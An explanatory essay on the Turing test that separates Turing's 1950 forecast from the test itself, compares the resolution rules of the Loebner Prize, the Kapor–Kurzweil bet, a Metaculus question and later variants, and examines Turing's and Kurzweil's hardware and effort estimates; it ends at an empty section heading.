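# Forecasting when machines will pass the Turing test, and what programmers' surprise at their machines proves

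## The test, the forecast and the claim about surprise

In the Turing test, a person exchanges typed messages with two hidden partners, a human and a computer, and has to say which is which. Alan Turing, a British mathematician then at the University of Manchester, proposed it as a test of machine intelligence in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), when the first electronic computers were only a few years old. He called it the imitation game. He also forecast how well computers would play it by the end of the century, and answered nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine. One of these objections goes back to the Victorian mathematician Ada Lovelace, and Turing's reply to it relies on the fact that machines can surprise the people who program them. Philosophers and computer scientists still argue about both the forecast and the reply.

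Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaced it with the imitation game. He thought that answering the original question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd.

### The imitation game

Suppose that Ruth, the questioner, sits alone in a room with a screen and a keyboard. Daniel sits in a second room with the same equipment, and a computer somewhere else runs a conversation program. Ruth knows her two partners only as X and Y, and she knows that one of them is a machine. She tells them both that she has just burnt a pan of rice and asks what they would do. X would leave it to soak and go out for chips. Y says it depends on the pan, and adds that his mother swore by vinegar. Ruth then asks each of them for 47 times 86. X takes half a minute and gives the right answer, 4,042.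 Y says he would need paper. When the time is up, Ruth has to say which one is the person. She chooses Y because of the remark about his mother and the vinegar, but Y is the program, so the machine wins the round.

Ruth tries to give the right answer, and Daniel tries to help her, probably best by telling the truth. He can also protest that he is the human, but this doesn't help, since the program can print the same protest. The program's designers built it to make her answer wrongly, and the rules let it tell any useful lie, such as making up a mother. Ruth may raise any subject, but she can't demand a practical demonstration. The players type so that she can't hear or see them, because Turing wanted to separate a person's physical capacities from their intellectual ones. A machine that printed correct sums instantly would be easy to spot. In Turing's own sample exchange, the hidden player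 takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gives 105,621, which is 100 too low.

Turing based the test on a parlour game. In his first version the hidden players are a man and a woman, and the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the questioner would go wrong as often as before. His benchmark therefore compared two impostors, the man and the machine. For this reason, the philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, treats the man–woman game as part of the scoring procedure. In *Turing Test*, their survey of the first fifty years of debate, Saygin, Cicekli and Akman similarly treat the woman as a neutral point against which to measure both the man and the machine.

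The paper is not consistent about this. A few pages later Turing gives the woman's part to a man. Some readers have concluded that the machine has to impersonate a woman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* takes the more common view, that the machine has to pass for a human being of either sex, and researchers now run this version. The standard Turing test has three parties, text-only conversation, a short time limit and ordinary questioners. Its usual score is the win rate, the share of games in which the questioner picks the machine as the human. Pure guessing would give 50%.

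In a simpler two-party test, the questioner talks to one partner and says whether it is human. Turing mentions something like it in passing, but *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) points out that the three-player game is the only one for which he gave a benchmark. The two-party form also changes the questioner's task. Ruth could compare X's answers with Y's, but with a single partner she would have to rely on her general idea of how people type.

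### What belongs to the test and what belongs to the forecast

Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. As Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) note in *Who are you?*, these figures belong to the forecast. They are not part of the test's criterion, though many later writers have treated them as the pass mark. Similarly, someone might forecast that a student at a school will clear 1.80 metres in the high jump by the summer. If nobody does, the forecast was wrong, but the high jump is still a sound test of jumping.

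Turing never set a time limit for the game, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test*, though every experiment so far has imposed one. When researchers lengthened the three-player game from five minutes to fifteen, some models still met the 50% benchmark, but by a narrower margin. Researchers can also choose what win rate counts as passing, whether 30%, as the forecast implies, 50%, or the rate human impostors achieve.

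The number of rounds is a third setting, and Turing gave no figure for it, even in the forecast. He wrote of an "average interrogator" and a percentage chance, and nobody can check either from a single conversation. Elsewhere in the paper he imagines using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics. Two years later, in the BBC radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), he replaced the lone questioner with a jury that has to judge "quite a number of times" and sometimes really is dealing with a man. The number of rounds needed depends on how well a machine could do by luck. Wellyanto and colleagues built a program to imitate one of themselves, and in 7 rounds out of 10, questioners who knew that author preferred the program to a friend attempting the same imitation. A fair coin tossed ten times would split at least that unevenly about one time in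 three. Over a hundred rounds, luck would produce the same 70% less than once in ten thousand attempts.

One person can consistently hold two different forecasts if they assume different settings for the test. Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, points to Turing's remark in the 1952 broadcast that it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. That puts the date at 2052 or later, while the paper puts it at roughly 2000. The two dates are compatible if the earlier one is for five minutes with an average questioner and the later one is for an unrestricted interrogation.

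Confusing the test with the forecast has had practical consequences. In 2014 a program posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, Eugene Goostman, fooled 33% of the judges at a competition, and reports followed that a machine had passed the Turing test. The score exceeds the 30% in Turing's forecast, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the trial was very small. Reaching 30% is also only what Turing expected of machines by 2000, and he never said that it would amount to thinking. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and reject the test because the forecast was wrong. The forecast could have been wrong by decades even if the test is a good one.

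### Two claims about passing

People who say they believe in the Turing test may mean either of two claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the Turing Test Claim, that passing the test under demanding enough conditions is good evidence of intelligence, from the Thinking Machine Claim, that a suitably programmed computer could pass. It recommends keeping them apart because an objection to one often doesn't affect the other. The cognitive scientist Robert French accepted that anything able to pass would be intelligent, but thought that no machine ever would pass. The philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could in principle pass without having any intelligence.

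Experiments can settle the second claim, and for short games they largely have. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports the first study to find that questioners judged language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large bodies of writing) to be human as often as they judged actual humans to be. Cameron Jones, who led the study, adds that the models need the right prompts. A forecast of when a machine will pass the test concerns only this second claim, so someone can name the right year and still be wrong about what a pass means.

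The more strongly one states the first claim, the more argument it needs. Turing called success in the game a "criterion" for thinking, and Copeland insists that he meant something weaker than a definition. If success defined thinking, nothing that thinks could lose. But Turing allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose, because it worked so differently from a man. Copeland compares success in the game to breathing unaided, which shows that someone is alive, although a patient on a ventilator is alive too. An intelligent machine whose principles forbade lying would also lose if it were asked "Are you a machine?"

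A weaker reading of the test, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is easier to defend. On this reading, each success makes it more probable that the machine is intelligent. The size of the increase depends on how long the questioning lasts, how skilled the questioners and the human player are, and how many rounds there have been. Turing never said how much any given score should raise the probability, so the test is badly underspecified as a measure of evidence. Success in a five-minute test with a casual questioner may be enough to make a forecast come true while providing rather little evidence of intelligence.

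### Surprise, and what "understanding" means

Lovelace wrote in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Her objection, as later writers put it, is that a computing machine originates nothing and does only what we know how to order it to do. Turing answered that machines surprised him very often. Originating something here means producing something new for which the machine, not its makers, deserves the credit, and people disagree about what that would take. Those who report a surprising result often want it to show that the machine also understands what it is doing. Whether a surprise can show this depends on which of two meanings of "understands" they intend.

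Understanding can mean behaving appropriately in new cases. Turing compared this to an oral examination, where the examiner wants to know whether the candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined a machine that has written a sonnet containing Shakespeare's "summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well, since it scans. The machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and Mr Pickwick would hardly mind that comparison. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one. A candidate who can keep answering like this, on questions nobody could have rehearsed, understands the line in this first sense.

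The word can also mean having the right inner workings. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of computing and AI research, pointed out in 1956 that a machine could in principle store a reply to every possible sequence of questions and look each one up as in a dictionary. Block later gave the best-known version of the idea and said such a machine would have the intelligence of a toaster. Its replies would be entirely appropriate, so if it doesn't understand, that must be because of how it produces them.

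No one will ever build that machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a calculation by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a table for a conversation of fifty exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. Copeland concludes that the example counts only against a definition of thinking, which would have to hold in every conceivable world, whereas Turing needed his test to work in this one. That seems right about the table, but a machine could still pass without the right workings, since physics may allow other ways of merely simulating intelligence.

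The two senses of understanding call for different evidence. If understanding is apt behaviour, transcripts are the evidence, and the best ones come from questions unlike any the machine has met before. A surprising output counts only to the extent that it was apt and the case was new. If understanding requires certain inner workings, a transcript is only a clue, and someone has to find out how the machine arrived at its answers. A programmer's surprise is then weak evidence, because it shows mainly that the programmer did not know the workings well enough to predict the result, which could be true whether or not the machine had the workings that understanding requires. Turing designed his game around behaviour. He expressly wanted to admit machines whose builders could not satisfactorily explain how they operated, and he expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely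 ignorant of what went on inside it.

When a machine surprises its programmer, it has done something the programmer did not expect. The programmer's expectation was a forecast, usually covering minutes or days rather than the half century of Turing's prediction. As with any failed forecast, one can ask exactly what the forecaster expected and on what grounds. The answer is often harder to recover than it is for a prediction about the Turing test. Turing published his prediction with a rough date and a percentage, but he kept his expectations about his own machines in his head and admitted that he had forgotten the assumptions behind them by the time the result came in.

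## First step: fix which test the forecast is about

In 1991, at the first contest for the Loebner Prize, a yearly competition based on the Turing test, a program fooled half of its judges. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The 1991 result did not settle their bet, because the two tests differ. The winning program kept to "whimsical conversation", and Powers, in *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize*, adds that it was unconvincing to anyone who knew the standard tricks. The bet requires two-hour interviews and sets no topic. People call both events passing the Turing test, but they will be 38 years apart if Kurzweil wins only at the deadline.

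A forecast of when a machine will pass therefore needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Turing's paper supplies few of them. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, points out that he didn't specify a time limit, a number of rounds, how many observers the machine must convince, or how qualified they must be. The article is criticizing Turing's claim that success would show thinking, but anyone forecasting a date for success has to fill the same gaps.

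### The settings

A test's length matters because some faults show only when they recur. In the Personal Imitation Game, a 2026 experiment in which a program posed as one particular man, a questioner noticed that it had said "Yo bruh" three times, with the same formatting each time. In a five-minute chat the phrase might have come up once. Test lengths have varied widely. Nine judges at a Loebner contest in Guildford had five minutes with each contestant, according to ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test*. Kurzweil and Kapor settled on two hours.

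The questioners' skill can matter as much as their time. ELIZA, a technically very simple program from the 1960s that parodied a psychotherapist, fooled many of the people who tried it. The first Loebner contest used a newspaper advertisement to recruit judges with no special expertise in computing. By 1998, Powers reports, AI experts made up half the panel, so that ELIZA's kind of trick would no longer be enough. When a machine imitates a particular person, the relevant skill is knowing that person. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an experiment in which programs did far better against strangers than against the person's acquaintances.

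Questioners who don't know that a machine may be present are easier to fool, because people normally assume they are writing to another person. Wellyanto and colleagues didn't tell their participants about the program. When asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it. Such a study measures whether a program escapes notice, whereas in the standard Turing test the questioner knows about the machine from the start and is looking for it.

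The number of human players changes what a score means. A judge who guesses at random will identify the machine half the time if there is one human player, but only one time in six if there are five. If half of the judges identify the machine, they are doing no better than chance with one human player, but three times better than chance with five. A test can also have more than one grade of pass. *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?* proposes an "exceptional pass" for a machine whose answers the judges rank highest, and which they identify as a machine no more often than they mistake humans for machines.

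Most versions of the test use text alone, but some add sound, sight or bodily action. Versions can also differ in whether the machine may use the internet during the test, a setting that Neumann, Reichenberger and Ziegler (2009) list in *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* but forecasters rarely mention. They thought outside help might count as cheating, and approved of a Loebner Prize rule that entrants hand over every necessary program on disc. That rule would now exclude any language model that its owner runs only on its own servers.

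### The Loebner medals

Hugh Loebner, an American business owner, offered three medals. According to the International Herald Tribune (2001), the bronze medal and $2,000 went each year to the most human program entered. The silver medal and $25,000 were for a program that could fool half the judges in text, and the gold medal and $100,000 were for one that also looked and sounded like a person. Some program wins bronze however poor the entries are, so news of a Loebner winner is not evidence that a program passed the Turing test.

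The gold medal had no firm criteria when it was attracting attention in the 1990s, so anyone forecasting when a machine would win it was partly forecasting its rules. In 1998, Powers noted that its audio-visual condition was still undefined and suggested borrowing "show and tell" from kindergarten. The judges would hand each contestant an object, and the contestant would talk about it using whatever senses it had. A deaf person given a musical instrument could still explain what it was for, so the human players would not need perfect sight or hearing.

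The Loebner Prize (2005) published exact rules for its silver medal ahead of the 2006 contest. Four programs competed against four humans before four judges. Each judge spent 27 minutes with each of four human–machine pairs, then divided 100 points between the human and the program according to how human each seemed, with no ties allowed. A program earned silver if at least two judges gave it 51 points or more.

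With only four comparisons, the result depends a lot on luck. A program that nobody could tell from a person would get the two wins it needs about 69% of the time. A clearly weaker program, which each judge had a one in four chance of preferring to the human, would get them 26% of the time.

Tying a forecast to a contest is also risky because the contest may end. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked its users *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*. The contest no longer runs, and the site resolved the question as "ambiguous", so none of the forecasts proved right or wrong.

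### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

Kapor and Kurzweil have $20,000 at stake, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), which appeared shortly after the publicity about Eugene Goostman. Kurzweil would have gained if the program had passed, but he found it lacking and posted a transcript of a conversation with it. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine actually passed.

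*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. A committee of three runs the test, with one member for each bettor and a third who takes a middle position. It appoints three judges and three human "foils", the people the computer has to match. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial. All the candidates try to seem human and may invent their life histories. The foils must have no machine enhancement of their intelligence, whether from an implant or an external computer, so they can't ask a chatbot for help.

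The computer then has to meet two conditions:

- **Verdicts.** Each judge calls each candidate human or machine. At least two of the three judges must call the computer human.
- **Ranking.** Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank, the middle one of its three, must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two foils.

The verdicts alone would depend heavily on how strict the judges were, because the rules don't require a judge to call exactly one candidate a machine. A lenient judge could call all four human, but would still have to compare them for the ranking.

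Suppose the judges are Ines, Tom and Farah, and the foils are Carol, Pete and Walter. Walter, a retired surveyor, writes in complete sentences and never makes a joke. Ines and Tom decide he is the machine. Farah likes his account of measuring a bog in the rain and correctly picks the computer. Their rankings are as follows.

| Candidate | Ines | Tom | Farah | Median rank | Called human by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
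| Computer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 of 3 judges |
| Carol | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 of 3 judges |
| Pete | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 of 3 judges |
| Walter | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 of 3 judges |

The computer meets the first condition because Ines and Tom called it human. Its median rank of 2 beats Walter's 1 but is below Carol's and Pete's, which are both 3. It needed to match or beat two foils and beat only Walter, so it fails the test, even though more judges called it human than called Walter human.

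A change in one judge's ranking would have reversed the result. Ines believed that both the computer and Pete were human. If she had put Pete second and the computer third, the computer's median would still be 2, but Pete's would drop to 2 as well. The computer would then match Pete and beat Walter, so it would pass.

Chance also plays a large role when the machine imitates people perfectly. If the judges could not tell the four candidates apart, ranked them at random and called only their lowest-ranked candidate a machine, the computer would pass a trial 9 times in 16, or 56% of the time. A full session has at least three trials, and the general rules don't say how many of them the computer must pass. With three independent trials, it would succeed 92% of the time if it had to pass only one, but 18% of the time if it had to pass all three. The committee can settle this in its detailed rules,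 but until it does, forecasters have to guess what it will decide.

A capable machine can win the bet only if someone calls a session. A bettor or committee member who calls one before the final session in 2029 must find the money for it. A computer could therefore pass years after one first became able to.

### The Metaculus test

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) defines each adjective in its title. "Long" means the AI communicates with judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means all the judges and all the humans competing with the AI have an expert understanding of current AI and its typical failures. "Adversarial" means the judges try in good faith to unmask the AI, and the human competitors try in good faith to show that they are human. The format is otherwise open, as long as it allows conversation in natural language.

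These conditions are harsher than those of the bet, which leaves the judges' expertise to the committee, but the pass mark is much more lenient. At least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human competitors. With five human competitors, this means that half of the judges must rate it above at least one of them. The other half could all identify the AI correctly, which is three times the rate expected from guessing, so a machine could pass while remaining fairly easy to detect.

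Ines, Tom and Farah's votes would satisfy this pass mark, because two of the three judges ranked the computer above Walter, who is one of the three human competitors. If everyone involved had been an expert on AI, the same interviews could have counted as a pass on Metaculus and a failure under the bet. Barnett (2020) rightly put the bet to Metaculus forecasters as a separate question, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

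The Metaculus question resolves when a credible document reports a suitable test, subject to the judgement of the site's administrators. As with the bet, somebody has to organise the test. The definition of "long" is also open to dispute, because it is unclear whether each judge needs two hours with the AI or whether several judges can share the two hours.

### Bodies, experts and friends

Some proposals change what the machine has to imitate. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, argued that exchanging messages is only a small part of what people can do, since they also recognise, handle and describe the things their words refer to. His Total Turing Test therefore calls for a robot that can do everything real people do in the world, so that people can't tell its behaviour from a real person's. The robot's appearance matters little, and Harnad thought film audiences had already grown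 used to lovable metal robots.

Whether passing the total test is a separate event from passing in text depends on an argument about meaning. Someone who tried to learn a language from a dictionary alone would keep looking up one unknown word after another, unless experience had already given some of the words a meaning. Harnad concluded that a machine would probably need a robot's contact with objects even to correspond convincingly. If so, as Powers observed, the first machine to pass in text should also be able to pass the total test. If Harnad was wrong, the two events are likely to be years apart.

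Language models without bodies have since matched humans in text games lasting five or fifteen minutes, but this doesn't refute Harnad. *Minds, Machines and Turing* (Harnad 2001) already required a machine to be able to correspond for a lifetime, so no machine could pass the text test in an evening or at a Loebner contest. Since no particular session would count as passing, forecasters would have to agree beforehand on how short a test they would accept as evidence.

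In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed a test of depth instead of breadth. Ordinary conversation ranges so widely, he explained, that a machine needs an enormous store of general knowledge to take part. His test would use three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a member of the US National Academies would question a hidden colleague and a hidden computer, setting problems and asking for explanations. The organisers could confine the conversation to technical jargon so that everyday language would not decide the outcome. The computer would pass if the judge in at least one field could not reliably tell it from the colleague.

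Feigenbaum took this one-in-three standard from Jim Gray, another computer scientist, whose version of the original challenge was to win the imitation game 30% of the time. The two fractions measure different things, because a machine that meets Gray's standard fools some questioners in every field, while a machine could pass Feigenbaum's test by being indistinguishable from a human expert in astrophysics and hopeless in biology. Feigenbaum also noticed that a machine far beyond human experts would be easy to spot from solutions and theories that no human had reached, so it would have to hide its ability in order to pass.

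*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) suggests a "Turing-AGI Test" based on whether a computer can do work tasks as well as a person one might hire. A machine could pass this test without seeming human at all, so a forecast for it is of little use for predicting when machines will pass the others.

In the Personal Imitation Game, which Wellyanto and colleagues published in November 2026, a machine must pass for a particular person. The questioner chats in a shared room for up to ten minutes with two players, the target, whom the questioner knows, and an impersonator. Asking what someone gave you for your birthday would settle the game at once, so the players have to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. Unrelated personal questions lead to disqualification.

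The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three friends and no machine. Questioners found the real target in 17 of 30 rounds, which is hardly better than guessing. The researchers then built a program to imitate the paper's lead author. It drew on 434,085 messages from his chats between 2013 and 2024, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The program won 7 of 10 rounds against a friend who was also imitating the author, as described earlier. It won 7 of 20 rounds against the author himself, a result that luck could also explain.

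The two results measure different things. A program may imitate a man better than his friends can and still lose to him. To be indistinguishable from him, it would have to win about half its rounds against him over a much longer series. Questioners who noticed something wrong mentioned too many emojis, and one said that the real author would have pushed back when called incompetent. A forecast about "passing" this game should specify the opponent, the number of rounds, and whether the questioners know that a machine is playing.

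The table below lists the settings for each version, starting with those in Turing's 1950 forecast.

| Version | Length | Questioners | Human comparison | Pass mark | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast | 5 minutes | Average; number not given | One person | Questioners right no more than 70% of the time | Text |
| Loebner silver, 2006 rules | 27 minutes per pair | Four judges | One person at a time, four in all | At least two judges find the program more human | Text |
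| Loebner gold | Not settled in 1998 | Panel of judges | Human players | Not settled in 1998 | Text, sound and vision |
| Kapor–Kurzweil | 2 hours per candidate | Three, chosen by the committee | Three foils | Two "human" verdicts, and a median rank matching two foils | Text |
| Metaculus | At least 2 hours | AI experts trying to unmask the machine | Expert humans; number not fixed | Half the judges rate it above 20% of the humans | Any that allows language |
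| Total Turing Test | A lifetime's capacity | People in general | Real people | Indistinguishable in everything people do | Language and bodily action |
| Feigenbaum test | Not fixed | National Academy members | One Academy member per field | Judge in one of three fields can't reliably tell | Technical language |
| Personal Imitation Game | Up to 10 minutes | People who know the target; not told of the AI in the 2026 study | The target, or a friend imitating the target | None fixed; guessing gives 50% | Text on a set topic |

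## Reasoning from hardware and human effort to a date

After choosing a version of the test, a forecaster still has to estimate when a machine will pass it. One way is to estimate how much storage and speed a human brain uses, work out when computers will have as much, and allow time for people to write the right program or for the machine to learn it. Turing reasoned roughly like this in 1950, and Kurzweil did so in much more detail when he made his bet with Kapor.

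Programmers can start before the hardware is ready, so the date depends on whether the hardware or the program is finished later. If computers match the brain in 2020 but the program takes until 2029, misjudging the hardware by five years doesn't change the forecast. The program is finished last in every version of the argument below, but people don't know how to measure the work it requires as they do storage and speed.

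### Turing's sum

Turing (1950) made his forecast for machines with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits, or 125 megabytes. He based this figure on estimates of the brain's storage, which ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favored the lower values and believed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of the total, with most of the rest probably holding visual impressions. He would therefore be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 binary digits to play the imitation game well, "at any rate against a blind man", who would have no such impressions for it to match. He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at twice that size.

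Nobody had measured what fraction of the brain's storage is used for thinking, and Turing could as easily have made other guesses. Someone who started from 10^13 binary digits, near the middle of the range of estimates he cited, and allowed a tenth of that for thinking would have called for a thousand times as much storage as he did.

Turing's forecast required only modest progress in hardware. He thought a store of 10^7 bits was already practicable, so storage had to grow a hundredfold in fifty years, to 10^9 bits, which means doubling about every seven and a half years. He saw no need for more speed, because the computer parts that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells. He called programming the main problem.

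Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He reckoned that about sixty people, working steadily through the fifty years, might finish the job:

60 workers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

This fills the store almost exactly if nobody takes a day off and, as Turing added, nothing goes into the wastepaper basket. If the team worked 250 days a year and threw away half of what it wrote, it would need 133 years to fill the store.

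Turing took the fifty years as given and calculated that the work would require about sixty people, so the sum does not derive the date. At the same rate, six hundred people could finish in five years, and six would need five hundred. He showed that finishing by 2000 was feasible, but he counted only the labour of writing the digits down, as if the sixty workers already knew what to write.

Turing wanted a faster method, so he suggested programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so people might have to write only a small part of the final program. He expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's, and he did not expect the first child machine to be good. If each machine needed twenty years of schooling before anyone could judge it, fifty years would be enough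 for two complete attempts, one after the other.

Rewards and punishments would not be enough to educate the machine. Turing noted that a pupil with no other contact with its teacher receives roughly one piece of information per reward or punishment. At one per second, supplying 10^9 binary digits would take nearly 32 years. He therefore wanted to give the machine orders in a symbolic language as well. He had taught one child machine a few things, but considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

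Language models resemble the child machine more than the work of the sixty programmers. Engineers write a comparatively short program, and the model acquires nearly everything else by learning to predict text. These models take up more storage than Turing allowed. Even a model with a billion adjustable numbers, small by present standards, takes up 1.6 × 10^10 binary digits at 16 digits per number. Turing's figure could still be large enough in principle, because nobody knows how small a program could do the same job.

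### From fifty years to at least a hundred

Scholars disagree about how literally to take the date. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, argues that Turing never intended the game as a practical experiment. On this reading, the 30% of wrong identifications expresses in round numbers Turing's prediction, two sentences later, that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, whom Copeland quotes, remembered Turing's paper as propaganda more than as a contribution to philosophy. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and said that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment.

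The propaganda explains why the forecast sounds so confident, but not why Turing estimated storage, speed and labour. Those estimates make more sense if he thought the date could be right or wrong.

In private, Turing was less sure, and took seriously the possibility that the hardware or the program would never arrive. In about June 1951 he wrote to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley, in a letter that Gonçalves publishes, that the difference between brains and machines was largely a matter of quantity. But a machine would probably need immensely more storage than anyone then had, "and possibly more than we shall ever have". Or there might be enough storage, but people "just won't find an appropriate programme". The letter doesn't contradict his forecast, because it is about matching a brain, which is harder than surviving five minutes of questions.

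In the 1952 broadcast, Turing predicted that it would take at least 100 years for a machine to succeed at the game with no questions barred. HuffPost UK's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test* treats the two dates as forecasts of different events: a good score in five-minute conversations by 2000, and an actual pass no earlier than about 2050.

One objection to this reading is that the questioner in the 1950 game could already raise almost any subject, as Proudfoot (2024) points out in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*. Turing might instead have become more pessimistic in two years. The reading still seems better, because the two games differ so much in difficulty. In either case, the 1950 calculation can't produce the longer figure. Another fifty years of work by the sixty programmers would only double the length of the program, and Turing never suggested that a hard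 test needed a program exactly twice as long.

### Kurzweil's route to 2029

Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, each argued his case alongside the rules of the bet. Kurzweil asked separately when machines would have the capacity of a brain and when people would understand the brain's methods well enough to copy them.

For capacity, he multiplied three numbers. He gave the brain a hundred billion neurons, with a thousand connections each, and supposed that each connection carries out 200 operations a second:

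10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 200 operations ≈ 2 × 10^16 operations per second

Kurzweil called this estimate conservatively high and expected ordinary silicon chips to reach it before 2020. He based this date on the trend in the cost of computing. He counted Moore's law, the observation that chips double in power at a steady rate, as the fifth stage of a longer history that ran from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. Each time one technology reached its limits, another replaced it. He expected Moore's law to end in about fifteen years, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide, and three-dimensional circuits to come next. He was extrapolating from four changes of technology to a fifth, but his date for brain-level hardware didn't depend on the fifth, since he thought flat silicon chips would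 be enough by then.

Kurzweil expected the methods to come from studying the brain. By 2002, he wrote, researchers had detailed mathematical models of several dozen of the brain's several hundred types of neuron, and had worked out the principles of about two dozen of its several hundred regions. He argued that scanners were improving exponentially, and that within 20 to 25 years engineers would be able to send scanners the size of blood cells through the capillaries to observe the brain's connections from close up. He concluded that people would understand the brain's principles of operation "well within thirty years". They would then build a system on the same principles and educate it. Once it had mastered basic language, it could read all of human literature at electronic speed.

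He answered the objection that nobody could engineer anything so complicated by arguing that the brain's initial design is small. He estimated that the human genome contains only 23 million bytes of useful information once its repetitions are removed, which was less than Microsoft Word took up. The wiring of an adult brain holds about a million times more information, and he attributed the difference to growth and experience. Twenty-three million bytes are 184 million binary digits. At Turing's estimated rate, his sixty programmers could write that many in less than eight and a half years, but they would still have to know which digits to write. The comparison also leaves out the living cell that a genome needs before it can build anything.

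AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the longer version of the argument from Kurzweil's book. Kurzweil wrote that brain-scanning resolution was doubling every year, that databases of brain scans and models were doubling about as fast, and that working models followed closely behind the data. AI Impacts objects that he never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress, so readers can't tell whether the software would be ready in time.

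The objection matters because the date depends on how quickly researchers come to understand the remaining regions. If "several hundred" regions means 400, going from 24 to 400 requires about four doublings. If the number of understood regions doubled every year, like the databases, researchers would have finished by 2006. With a doubling time of five years they would finish in 2022, and with ten years, in the 2040s. Kurzweil's text gives no reason to choose one of these rates, and counting regions ignores differences in how hard they are to understand.

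Language models reached human scores in short text games by learning directly from huge quantities of text, without their makers first copying the brain region by region from scans. Kurzweil had placed learning from text after this reverse engineering. His estimate of when people would understand the brain is therefore little help in predicting when a machine could hold a convincing conversation.

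### What a factor of ten does to the date

Because the hardware trend is exponential, even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the hardware date by only a few years. Computing power grows tenfold in 3.3 doublings, so a forecaster who has underestimated the brain by a factor of ten must add 3.3 doubling times to the date.

In his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?*, Jim Gray (1999) said that performance for a given price doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. He gave Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months. The last column of the table below shows the delay if an estimate is off by a factor of 100,000, the ratio between the highest and lowest figures Turing quoted for the brain's storage.

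| Doubling time | Delay if the brain needs 10 times more | Delay if it needs 100,000 times more |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 23 years | 116 years |
| 2.3 years | 7.6 years | 38 years |
| 18 months | 5 years | 25 years |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 17 years |

If computing power doubles every year and the brain requires ten times more computation than Kurzweil thought, his date for adequate hardware moves from 2020 to 2023. A hundredfold error would move it only to late 2026. Neither delay would change his forecast of a pass by 2029, which depended on when the software would be ready. Overestimating the brain's requirements would not change the forecast either. Kurzweil reported that once engineers understand a brain region, they can reproduce it with about a thousandth of the computation that its neurons could theoretically perform. If this holds for the whole brain, the hardware would be ready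 about ten years sooner, but a pass would still depend on the software.

The delay would shrink further if the doubling time itself kept falling, as Kurzweil expected. In figures AI Impacts takes from his book, a thousand dollars buys 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10^26 in the mid-2040s. That would require computing power per dollar to double every five or six months, so a factor of ten would mean a delay of less than two years.

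The same factor of ten, applied to the software, can ruin the forecast. Kurzweil's bet gave researchers 27 years, from 2002 to 2029. If they had ten times as much to discover, and their output doubled every year, they would again be a little over three years late. Gray thought that the scientific output of computing grew much more slowly than the machines did, with the literature doubling about every five years. At that rate they would be some 17 years late. If they made discoveries at a constant rate, the 27 years would become 270. Whether the brain performs 10^14 or 10^16 operations a second changes the date by only a few years, but whether understanding grows exponentially or steadily can change it by centuries.

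### Gray's missing idea

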